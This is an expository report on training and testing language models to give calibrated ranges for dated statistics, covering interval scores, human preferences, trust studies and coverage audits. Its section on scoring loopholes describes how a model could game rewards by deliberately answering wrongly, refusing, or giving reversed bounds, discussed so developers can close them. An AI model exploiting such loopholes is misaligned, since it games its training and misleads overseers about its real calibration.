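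Tan and colleagues also connect such rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model gains points on average by answering only if it is more than 90% sure. RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the scores from these quizzes over all values of *t*. Stating 60% confidence is equivalent to answering in every quiz where *t* is below 0.6 and declining in the rest.

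### Whether the interval score has the same loophole

A model scored on predicting whether its own answer is correct can guarantee an accurate prediction by deliberately answering wrongly. It can't do this with a range for New York's population, because its reply doesn't change how many people live there. It can improve its expected interval score only by placing its bounds better or by learning more about the number.

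Training with the interval score requires no separate reward for accuracy. If errors follow a bell curve, the average score of the best 90% range is 4.1 times the errors' standard deviation, so halving the errors halves the score.

The scoring program still needs rules for other loopholes:

- **Refusals.** The interval score is a penalty, so the best possible reward is zero. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), which trains a model to predict how fast programs run, gives zero reward for an unreadable forecast. Combined with an interval score, that rule would make refusing better than any range. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) instead scores invalid output at least as badly as the worst valid forecast. The interval score has no worst value, so the developer has to choose a charge. With a charge of 4.1 on the logarithmic scale, refusing pays only if a 90% range would have to run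 from about a fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate.
- **Reversed bounds.** Suppose the true value is 13 and the model gives a lower bound of 13.1 and an upper bound of 3. The "width" is −10.1. A program that charges only for missing the lower bound adds 20 × 0.1 = 2, for a total of −8.1, which is better than any honest score. The program should treat such a range as invalid.
- **Caps.** A developer may want to limit the penalty for huge misses, such as confusing millions with billions. But if the limit is lower than the cost of an honest wide range, the model does better by giving a single number. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, notes a related problem: the logarithmic score for probabilities no longer strictly favours honesty once the program sets a minimum probability. Limiting the bounds a model may give is safer than limiting the penalty.
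- **Differences of scale.** The logarithmic score that Qin and Andriushchenko use makes villages and countries comparable. For growth rates, which can be negative, the developer can divide the ordinary score by the typical change in that series. The divisor must not depend on the model's answer, or the model could influence it.

### Training on whole distributions

The closest experiment to training language models for numerical ranges is by Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. Their model gives single numbers, but it answers each training question 12 times, and the reward depends on the whole set of answers:

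reward of the set = −(average distance to the true value) + ½ × (average distance between answers)

A set of answers can be scored with the negative of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which scores a whole distribution instead of two bounds. Each answer's reward is the difference it makes to the set's score. If the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, the set scores −2.00 for average error plus 1.11 for spread, or −0.89. Without the 8 it would score −1.25, so the reward for the 8 is 0.36. The reward for the 4 is also 0.36, but the reward for the 3 is only 0.11 because the 4 is on the same side of the true value and closer to it. A reward based on squared error would have been lowest for the 8, and training would have moved all the answers towards one value.

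Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of programs and three properties of molecules. At test time they built 90% ranges from repeated answers and measured how far coverage was from 90%. The average gap was 42 percentage points after training on squared error, 15 after training the model to reproduce the correct numbers, and 3 with the new reward. Coverage can be at most 10 points above 90%, so the 42-point gap must come mainly from ranges that were too narrow.

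Predictions also became more accurate. But the researchers had already used past data to correct the spread of all three models' answers, so training alone does not account for the 3 points. The method also needs 32 answers to produce one distribution, and the model never learns to state a range itself.

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate ranges from the probabilities a model assigns to digits, without sampling repeated answers. If a model always writes three digits, the probability of a number from 440 to 449 is the probability that the first two digits are 44. Any range can be split into a few such groups, so a program can add their probabilities to get the range's exact probability. It can also find the 5th and 95th percentiles one digit at a time, which gives a 90% range.

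News articles often round official statistics. "8.5 million" means a number between 8.45 and 8.55 million, and "more than a million" gives only a lower bound. Yan and colleagues train the model to put probability anywhere in the range that such a statement allows, which would suit these statistics. In a test on artificial data where only a tenth of the training numbers were exact, the error in the learned distribution was 56% lower than when they discarded the inexact numbers, and 76% lower than when they replaced each inexact number with a single representative value.

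When all the numbers were exact, ordinary training on the correct digits did slightly better than training on the CRPS (0.2165 against 0.2197, where lower is better). This result may differ from the large advantage that Park and colleagues found because Yan and colleagues read the model's full distribution over a fixed set of numbers, while Park and colleagues sampled freely written answers. A special reward may matter less when the developer can read the probabilities directly.

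Other methods produce only part of the information needed for a range. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) rewards a model according to the size of its error and trains a second network, the critic, to predict that reward. The paper uses the prediction as a confidence signal, but a developer could turn it into a range. If the critic predicts an average error of 100,000 people and errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range extends about 206,000 people on either side of the model's estimate.

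### Rewarding coverage and width directly

*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes coverage and width in the reward used to train its model, TabCon. TabCon reads a table of data and gives a range for an average, such as the average outcome for cases with certain characteristics. It is not a language model. The researchers generated the training data, so they knew the true averages.

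TabCon first learns three distributions of its likely error: a general one, one for data where its ranges tend to be too narrow, and one for data where they tend to be too wide. Reinforcement learning then trains it to choose a mix of these distributions for each table. The reward favours narrow ranges and penalises coverage that differs from the stated level, much more heavily when coverage is too low than when it is too high. It also penalises lopsided ranges and any mix with worse coverage than the general distribution.

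The 95% ranges contained the true value 95.3 to 96.5% of the time across four groups of tests, including one with deliberately difficult data. Ranges from the bootstrap, a standard method that repeats the estimate on resampled data, contained it only 59 to 73% of the time.

Applying this reward to a language model would be risky, because the model could reach the right coverage by mixing absurdly wide ranges with impossible ones. TabCon can't do this because it only controls how three sensible distributions are mixed, whereas a language model can write any bounds. The interval score is safer because it is calculated separately for each range. A developer who considers ranges that are too narrow worse than ranges that are too wide can ask for a higher stated confidence level.

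### A training recipe for dated numbers

None of these experiments trains a model to widen its ranges as a remembered number gets older, or uses an interval score to reward a language model's stated ranges. The following recipe therefore combines tested parts with inferences.

1. **Collect dated questions with known later values.** The values should come from after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model may have memorised earlier ones. Each question needs a definition, a reference date and a rule for which vintage counts as true. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on dated questions whose outcomes came later, but it asked for probabilities of events, so using such questions for ranges is an inference.
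2. **Vary the query date and state it in the prompt.** The model should see questions about the same series a month, a year and three years after the value it holds. *Future-as-Label* mixed short and long forecasts, but nobody in these studies varied the age of a remembered statistic. For a new model, the longer gaps require an old value and its date in the prompt. Such questions train the model to allow for drift but not for its own memory errors, so the developer should mix them with questions it must answer from memory.
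3. **Ask for several stated levels, such as 50%, 80% and 90%.** Otherwise the model may learn one width and use it for every level. Missing by one unit costs 4 points at 50% and 20 at 90%, so the developer should multiply each score by α/2, which makes the cost 1 at every level. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) trained models to predict 99 percentiles on a logarithmic scale, but not to state ranges in words.
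4. **Score the ranges with the logarithmic interval score and the rules above.** The mathematics favours honest bounds, but this reward is untested for language models.
5. **Compare several answers to the same question.** *Future-as-Label* used four and Park and colleagues used 12. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Many methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which would make a trivial difference between two good ranges count as much as a large one. Both Tan and colleagues and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leave out this division, again for probabilities.
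6. **Keep some series and periods out of training.** A model trained on New York's new population figure may simply memorise it and then give a narrow range that happens to be right. Damani and colleagues showed why unfamiliar questions matter, since RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on them. Holding out later periods as well is an inference from the way conditions change.

If the model often gets the format wrong, the developer can first train it on a few hundred example answers. In the maths experiments by Damani and colleagues, this step gave the best calibration but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

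### The reward for a slow and a fast number

Take the city and the share from the section on drift. The city had 1,000,000 residents 2.5 years ago, and the share cost 100 eighteen months ago. Suppose the true values are now 1,040,000 and 150. If the model gives a 90% range of 1% either side of the old value, its logarithmic scores are

city: ln(1.01/0.99) + 20 × ln(1.04/1.01) = 0.02 + 0.59 = 0.61

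share: ln(101/99) + 20 × ln(150/101) = 0.02 + 7.91 = 7.93

The reward is the negative of the score. The table compares this range with two others. If the drift formulas are right, the best possible range has an average score of 0.066 for the city and 2.53 for the share. The last two columns divide each score by the corresponding average.

| Stated range | City | Share | City, divided | Share, divided |
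|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of the old value | 0.61 | 7.93 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Drift formula (0.998–1.052 million, 37–274) | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half to double the old value | 1.39 | 1.39 | 21.0 | 0.5 |

Taking logarithms removes differences in how large the numbers are, but not in how fast they change. With logarithms alone, even the best ranges for share prices would score nearly 40 times as high as those for the city, so training would concentrate on shares. Dividing each score by a number fixed in advance prevents this without changing which range is best.

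For the share, the range from half to double the old price scored better than the correct 90% range because the price happened to end at 150. If the drift formula is right, the half-to-double range contains the price only 74% of the time, and its average score is worse (2.96 against 2.53). An overconfident range can therefore score better than the correct one on a single outcome, though not on average over many outcomes.

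In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to give win probabilities during American football games and found that rewarding them for the realised outcomes did not work. With official statistics, a thousand new city populations from one release may provide far fewer than a thousand independent examples of how populations change.

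Instead of training a model, developers can correct its ranges afterwards, which takes only a few hundred past questions and leaves the model unchanged. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison of the two approaches with the same data, model and computing power. Training could do better if the model learned which numbers change quickly, since a single correction factor widens the ranges for New York and Celina by the same proportion. Developers should therefore start with the correction, then check whether training makes the corrected ranges narrower at the same coverage.

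## When to answer with a single number, a range or both

A range that contains the true value nine times in ten can still be too wide to be useful. For a share that cost 100 eighteen months ago, the drift formula gave a range of 37 to 274, which would hardly help anyone decide whether to sell. A single number is easier to use but doesn't show how wrong it may be. Which one the assistant should give depends on how people read numbers and what the user wants to do with the answer.

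### Accuracy against informativeness

Widening a range makes it more likely to contain the true value but tells the reader less. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies of how people weigh accuracy against informativeness, asking participants to rank estimates by preference. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) describes one of the questions. Participants learned that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, then compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the correct number.

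Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula that Yaniv and Foster proposed to predict such preferences:

score = |*t* − *m*| / *g* + *w* × ln(*g*)

Here *t* is the true value, *m* the middle of the range and *g* its width. The weight *w*, which Yaniv and Foster estimated at 0.74, shows how much people care about narrowness. People should prefer the range with the lower score. For the UN question, the scores are

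140–150: 14/10 + 0.74 × ln(10) = 1.40 + 1.70 = 3.10

50–300: 16/250 + 0.74 × ln(250) = 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15

The formula predicts preferences, but it would be a bad target for training. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges 1.08 standard deviations wide get the best average score, but they contain the true value only 41% of the time. The interval score instead rewards ranges that contain the true value as often as stated.

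People also seem to care more about whether a range contains the actual price when they imagine having money at stake. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students to imagine that they owned ten shares and had to decide whether to sell. The students saw price forecasts, each a range shown with the eventual price, and said how much they would pay for each one. On average, they offered $33.32 for ranges that contained the price and $26.86 for ranges that missed it. After allowing for other differences between the forecasts, they offered about $4 more if the range contained the price and about $2.50 less for each extra dollar of width. The sample was small, and nobody had to pay.

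In both studies, participants saw the true value before they judged the range. Users of an assistant usually can't see it, so a narrow range looks better to them even if it later turns out to be wrong. Training an assistant on users' ratings may therefore reward ranges that are too narrow.

### Narrow ranges as a convention

Yaniv and Foster explain people's narrow ranges partly by the expectation that speakers be informative as well as truthful. A forecast that inflation will be between 2 and 20% fails to meet that expectation even if it is correct. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they compare two people who both arrive at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00" seems later than the one who said "fivish", because the first promise was more precise. On this view, a speaker uses the width of a range to indicate roughly how large an error to expect, without promising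 that the range contains the truth.

Their 1997 experiments support this. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions under different instructions:

| Instruction | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Choose a comfortable level of precision, as if a friend had asked | 55% |
| Give a range that is 95% certain to contain the answer | 43% |
| Give a best guess and a likely error either way | 45% |

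The ranges were about equally wide in all three groups, so people who had to be 95% certain answered much as they would have answered a friend. The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger. To reach 95% coverage, the median person in the second group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Making an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population just five times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide gives a negative lower bound.

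Language models learn from text in which people follow this convention, which could explain part of the models' overconfidence. But the convention doesn't justify putting "90%" on a range that contains the true value half the time. A friend who hears "fivish" knows the convention, but a reader who sees "90%" can't tell that the writer meant something closer to 50%. The habit can also cost people money. Yaniv and Foster cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people guessing a person's field of study often chose a narrow category, such as physics, even when a broader one that included it, such as natural sciences, had a higher expected payoff.

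An assistant can give a narrower, more informative range without misstating its confidence by choosing a lower confidence level. If errors follow a bell curve, a 50% range is only 41% as wide as a 90% range. For the city from the section on drift, the 90% range was 0.998 to 1.052 million, and the 50% range is 1.014 to 1.036 million. The assistant could say that the population is "as likely as not" to be in the narrower range, but it would be wrong to call that a 90% range.

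### How ranges and hedges affect trust

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others were also given a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or told that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

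The table shows the combined effects across the four experiments, compared with giving the number alone. Effects are in standard deviations of people's answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Number with a range | Number with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

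The verbal statement did much more damage to trust than the range, perhaps because it left readers to imagine how large the error might be. Three further results bear on how an assistant should word its answers:

- **"Estimated" is not enough.** Adding this word to a number did not make the number seem more uncertain, and neither did "around".
- **The best estimate should stay.** In the third experiment, a range next to the number did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range that replaced it did.
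- **Readers hardly react to width.** Halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Without context, people may not know whether a range is wide or narrow, so the assistant should explain what the range means for their question.

In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. The version with a range gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Its readers thought the figure was slightly less certain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much.

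In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about deaths in either the past week or the coming one. The range did not significantly reduce trust in either case, which is encouraging for an assistant that has to project an old figure forward. But it didn't make the number seem significantly more uncertain either, so some readers may have overlooked it.

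These averages can also combine opposite reactions. In one group of studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The experiments show that fear of losing readers' trust is a weak reason to leave out a range. They measured what people thought of the numbers, but not whether people made better decisions with them. Readers should also trust a two-year-old population figure less than a new one, so unchanged trust is not always a good result.

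### Uncertainty in answers from AI

The numbers in those experiments came from official reports and scientific models, and readers may react differently to an assistant. Research on AI answers has mostly tested other ways of showing uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people answering medical questions. According to the research summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), such phrases influence both trust and how much people rely on the answer, but the effects depend heavily on the exact wording.

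In a study by Kellij (2025), 606 people watched videos of an emergency worker using a chatbot, and some saw that the chatbot was about 75% certain. Neither this number nor a colour code changed trust significantly. The 75% was a confidence level for an answer, though, not a range around a number.

Showing uncertainty can discourage people from checking an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty at several levels of detail. Marking it for single words or word pieces made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it for the relations between parts of an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less. Users might respond to a range in the same way, feeling that the assistant has already done the checking. So when the range could change a decision, the assistant should also name the source that has the current figure.

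### Rounding to a coarser answer

An assistant can also show uncertainty by rounding. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it uses finer units. "8,478,072 residents" may therefore sound more reliable than "8.5 million", even if both come from the same outdated estimate.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, tested less detailed answers from language models. Asked when Barack Obama was born, a model can correctly answer "4 August 1961" or "1961", but most tests accept only one level of detail. They added less detailed correct answers to an existing set of questions. They also proposed a method called DRAG, which combines several of a model's answers into one with a level of detail meant to match the model's uncertainty. When the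 test accepted less detailed answers, DRAG increased accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rarely mentioned subjects.

For dated numbers, this method has the same weakness as repeated sampling, because the assistant recalls a memorised figure unrounded every time, however old it is. The assistant therefore has to use the figure's age and the usual size of revisions to decide how far to round.

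Rounding is a crude substitute for a range. It removes digits that the assistant can't support, but it doesn't show how far the number may have moved. For example, an assistant that gives New York City's population as "8.5 million" states no probability, and the Census Bureau's revised figure for July 2024 rounds to 8.6 million.

### A rule based on the user's decision

Developers' general guidance leaves much of this choice to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the guideline "Express uncertainty" appeared in an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed style guidance. Neither that guideline nor a commitment to honesty determines whether a particular population figure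 needs a range.

The Federal Reserve Board's recall study and QuantSightBench both found that models sometimes give ranges unprompted, but giving them when they matter would be more useful. Under the following rule, the assistant decides when a range matters by considering what the user would do if the true value were at the lower bound, and what they would do if it were at the upper bound.

1. **If they would do the same thing, give one number with its date.** The drift is too small to matter for this decision.
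2. **If they would do different things, give the number and the range.** Name the point at which the decision would change.
3. **If the range is too wide to help, don't present any estimate as current.** Give the old value with its date and name a source for the new one.

An assistant has to establish which quantity the user means before choosing between a single number and a range. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) recommends a range when an outcome varies, such as 20 to 45 minutes for a drive across Manhattan. But if someone asks for a car's fuel economy without specifying city or motorway driving, it recommends giving both figures or asking which one the user wants. The same applies when a figure could refer to either a city or its metropolitan area.

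For example, the city from the drift section had 1,000,000 residents in mid-2024 and probably has about 1,025,000 now, with a standard deviation of 1.6%. If the user wants to know whether it is larger than a city of 400,000, one number is enough, because the answer is the same anywhere in the range. If the user is asking about a grant available only to cities with more than a million residents, the range matters, because there is a 6% chance that the city doesn't qualify.

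Whether that 6% deserves attention depends on the cost of a mistake. Checking the number is worthwhile if

chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of checking

Suppose there is about a 6% chance that the city doesn't qualify, and that an application would then waste $10,000 of work. The expected loss is about $600, far more than it costs to look up the latest estimate. If the user is only settling a $10 bet, the expected loss is about 60 cents. A threshold just outside a 90% range can still matter, because there is nearly a 5% chance that the true value lies beyond it. When a mistake would be expensive, the assistant should give a wider range, such as a 99% range.

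Often the assistant won't know how the user plans to use the number. It can then give the number and its date, and add the range in a short clause if the range might matter for common uses. An assistant with a search tool should look for a newer figure first, then apply the rule to any remaining uncertainty.

People do something similar to the third case when they can, though it may seem unhelpful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a question often can't find an answer that is precise enough to be informative but broad enough to be confident in. Many then gave a precise answer despite their low confidence. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it to avoid this conflict. An assistant that guesses may also discourage its user from saying "don't know", since *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people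 with AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong.

### Good and bad answers

The following answers use the three examples from the section on drift. The user asks in December 2026, and the assistant answers from memory.

**A population.** For a rough comparison with a much smaller city, a good answer is short:

> The city had about 1 million residents in mid-2024.

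"The city has 1,000,000 residents" would be worse because it presents an old figure as current and sounds exact. For the question about the grant, the user needs more:

> The city probably has about 1.03 million residents now, with a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.05 million. I projected this from the mid-2024 estimate. There is a small chance that the population is below the limit of one million, so I suggest checking the statistics office's latest estimate before you apply.

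**A share price.** The formula gives a range of 37 to 274 for the price today. "The share costs 100" is misleading, and "the share costs between 37 and 274" is accurate but of little use to someone who wants to sell. A better answer is:

> The share closed at 100 in early June 2025. That price is too old to indicate today's, because there is about a one-in-four chance that it has since more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Your broker or the stock exchange will have a current quote.

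The old price is still worth including. It shows that the share used to cost about 100 rather than 10,000, and it may be all that someone asking about the past needs.

**An unemployment rate.** Suppose a small lender has a plan that would lose money if unemployment were above 6%. The last rate the assistant remembers is 4.2%, from December 2024. "Unemployment is currently an estimated 4.2%" would be a bad answer, because the word "estimated" hardly conveys any uncertainty. Adding that the rate "could be somewhat higher or lower" would reduce the lender's trust without showing whether 6% is plausible. The model in which unemployment returns to a long-run mean supports a better answer:

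> Unemployment was 4.2% in December 2024. It is now probably about 4.6%, with a 90% range of 2.5 to 6.6%. There is roughly a one-in-eight chance that it is above 6%, so I'd check the latest official rate before going ahead.

If the user were instead writing a news report on this month's rate, the same range would be too wide, so the assistant should give only the dated figure and name the statistics office that publishes the new one.

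All these answers depend on the ranges containing the true value as often as their labels indicate. If the developer hasn't tested this, a label of "90%" may do more harm than good, because readers can't tell it from a reliable one. The assistant can still give the date and say why the number may have changed.

### Whether ranges clutter answers

Someone who asks for a population usually wants a single number, and an answer full of bounds and probabilities is tiring to read. If every number came with a range, users would probably learn to skip the ranges.

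This is a good argument against putting a range on every number, but the rule requires one only when the two bounds would lead to different decisions. Many everyday questions don't meet this condition, and their answers need only a date, which adds two or three words. Rounding partly makes up for the extra words, since "about 1 million" is easier to read than "1,000,000".

When a range is necessary, it can be short. The BBC article gave its range in four words, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", without reducing readers' trust. In a table, one note can replace dozens of ranges. For example, the assistant could write under a column of first estimates of US quarterly growth that later revisions move about nine in ten of these figures by less than 2.6 percentage points.

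A short answer can mislead the user when the assistant misjudges what they need. Someone who asks for the city's population without mentioning the grant would get only "about 1 million in mid-2024" and might assume that the city qualifies. The date at least shows that the figure is old, and without it the user would have no reason to ask for a range.

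## Testing whether ranges hold up as numbers age

A developer can justify calling an assistant's ranges "90%" ranges only by checking how often they contain the true value. An assistant that passes this check with three-month-old figures may fail it with two-year-old ones, so the test has to cover both. No published study has run this test on statistics that models learned in training, but studies of forecasting and factual recall have solved many of the practical problems.

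### An audit in six steps

1. **Choose the series before seeing any answers.** The tester should draw cities, prices and economic series at random from official lists, so that Celina is as likely to appear as New York. The lists should include countries that models know less about.
2. **Fix the definition and the vintage.** "The population of New York" becomes "the number of residents of New York City on 1 July 2025". The tester also decides in advance which published figure counts as true, such as the latest one available on the day of scoring.
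3. **Record the dates.** For each answer, the tester notes the query date, the date in the question, the model version and whether the model could search. The age of the value also depends on which figure the model remembers. The tester can ask for that figure in a separate conversation and find its reference date in old releases, since models often misdate what they know. A second version of each question supplies the old figure and its date, which removes errors of memory.
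4. **Ask for a best estimate and for ranges at several levels,** such as 50%, 80% and 90%. A fixed format lets a program read the bounds and check that the 90% range contains the 50% range.
5. **Score every range.** The tester calculates coverage, relative width and the interval score, then does the same for ranges from a simple drift formula. If the model does no better than the formula, the developer can use the formula instead.
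6. **Report the results by age, type of number and country,** with the number of questions in each group and the number of answers without a usable range.

### How a good average can hide bad ranges

Suppose a tester asks a model 400 questions about mortgage rates. The model's last known value is six months old for half the questions and 18 months old for the other half. Assume rates follow a random walk and the standard deviation of the error is 1 percentage point after six months, which makes it √3 ≈ 1.73 points after 18 months. The model gives a 90% range of ±2.33 points regardless of the value's age.

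| Age of the value | Questions | Coverage | Width | Average interval score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 | 98% | 4.7 points | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 18 months | 200 | 82% | 4.7 points | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| All | 400 | 90% | 4.7 points | 6.2 | 5.6 |

Overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the model never widened its ranges for older values. To cover 90% of values in each group, the ranges should be 29% narrower for recent values and 22% wider for old ones. Its current ranges for old values miss the true value 18% of the time instead of 10%.

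Some forecasting models built for numbers also produce ranges that widen too little. *TinyCast* predicts a series in blocks and treats the median of each predicted block as if it had actually happened when predicting the next, so the uncertainty does not build up as it should. Its developers therefore report coverage separately for short and long forecasts.

### How many questions are enough

If a share *p* of the ranges contains the true value, the standard error of the measured coverage over *n* independent questions is

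√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 400 questions and 4.2 with 50. A measured coverage of 84% is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence if it comes from 400 questions, but with 50 it could easily be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every test result.

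Testers usually calculate a 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for the small groups in an audit. In Anglin's simulations (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), such intervals often contained the true share less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 50 cases and the share was high. Sometimes they contained it 60% of the time or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the same method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

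The Wilson interval is a better choice than the usual method. In effect, it adds about four imaginary questions and counts half of them as hits, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 45 of 50 ranges contain the true value, the usual method gives an interval of 82 to 98%, and the Wilson interval is 79 to 96%.

Anglin also calculates how many cases a tester needs. For a true share of 90%, about 140 independent cases give a margin of ±5 percentage points, and about 550 give ±2.5. An audit with four age groups and three types of number has 12 combinations, so even a ±5-point margin for each requires about 1,700 cases in total.

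### Questions that fail together

Many questions about official statistics share a source, such as one release of city populations or the survey report behind most of the answers in NaijaFacts. An assistant's ranges for these questions may contain or miss the correct figures together, so they provide less evidence than ranges for the same number of independent questions would.

Survey researchers measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

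design effect = 1 + ρ × (*B* − 1)

Here *B* is the number of questions from each report, and ρ is the correlation between hits within a report, from 0 for independent questions to 1 if they all hit or miss together. Suppose there are 20 reports with 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, so the 400 questions carry as much information as 83 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 3.3 points.

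The effect can be just as large in practice. When Miller allowed for such groups in a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times the ordinary one. The test therefore gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would.

This correction needs many separate groups. A recession that raises unemployment in 20 countries is one event, even if 20 statistical offices report it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a US presidential election that affects many other questions. A forecaster who assumes one winner has a good chance of topping the ranking and an equal chance of failing badly. Similarly, a model that never allows for recessions will seem well calibrated in a calm year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods, each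 with its own starting date.

Another approach is to allow only one question per real-world event, as Tao, Li and Fan (2026) do in *ForecastGym*, a benchmark for forecasting agents. For city populations, that rule might leave only one city per data release, so it makes more sense to keep all the cities and report the number of releases next to the number of questions.

### Why a tolerance does not measure coverage

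Most tests of factual recall grade single numbers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that models answer from memory, accept numbers close to the correct one. How close depends on the quantity:

- small counts, up to 50, must match exactly
- quantities from 51 to 10,000 may usually be off by about 1%
- larger quantities may usually be off by about 5%.

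For example, 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019. The test accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 is correct.

This is a sensible way to grade a single number, but the tester chooses the margin, so the grade doesn't reflect the model's own uncertainty. Suppose two models put New York's population in July 2025 at 8.6 million, one "give or take 10,000" and the other "give or take 200,000". The official figure is 8,584,629. Both models get the same grade, although only the second range contains the official figure.

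A 5% tolerance would also hide most of the drift in a number that changes slowly. For example, New York City's 2020 census count of 8,804,190 would be marked correct as the population in July 2025. Auditors testing ranges could still apply a tolerance to the best estimate, as long as they report the result as the estimate's accuracy.

The grading instructions give no credit for cautious wording. If the correct answer is 120,000, they count "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted. A range without a best estimate would probably get the same grade, which is another reason to ask for both.

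### Counting the answers without a range

The results of Haas and colleagues also show how much refusals can distort a comparison:

| Model | Questions attempted | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 53.8% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 54.1% | 19.2% |

The two models look equally accurate if the tester counts only attempted questions. Coverage has the same weakness. Suppose one model gives ranges for all 400 questions in an audit, and 320 of those ranges contain the true value. Another model gives only 200 ranges, and 180 contain it. The second model has higher coverage, 90% against 80%, perhaps only because it skipped the hard questions. If missing ranges count as misses, its coverage is 45%.

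For each age group of figures, a tester should report both percentages and the share of questions that got no range, because models may decline to give one more often when their figures are old. The interval score needs a penalty for refusals, as it does in training. The tester can add one by replacing each missing range with a very wide one, such as from a fifth of the last published figure to five times that figure.

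Missing ranges affect coverage most in small tests. Leban and colleagues ran one version of their test with seven tasks per run and another with 34. They calculated coverage only from valid ranges, so they had fewer to count when a model returned no range. With seven ranges, each one that misses the true value lowers coverage by about 14 percentage points.

In ordinary use, the assistant can still be right to decline to give a range when any honest one would be too wide to help. The tester can therefore run the questions twice, first requiring a range in order to test it, then letting the assistant answer as it normally would to see how often users would get one.

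### Answer keys that go out of date

A test's answer key can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023. One set still lists China as the world's most populous country, although India has since overtaken it.

A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change, which made up 2% to 20% of each set. In July 2025, a program searched the web for the current answers, and another model compared them with the stored ones. Jiang and colleagues report that 24% to 64% of the stored answers to these questions were outdated.

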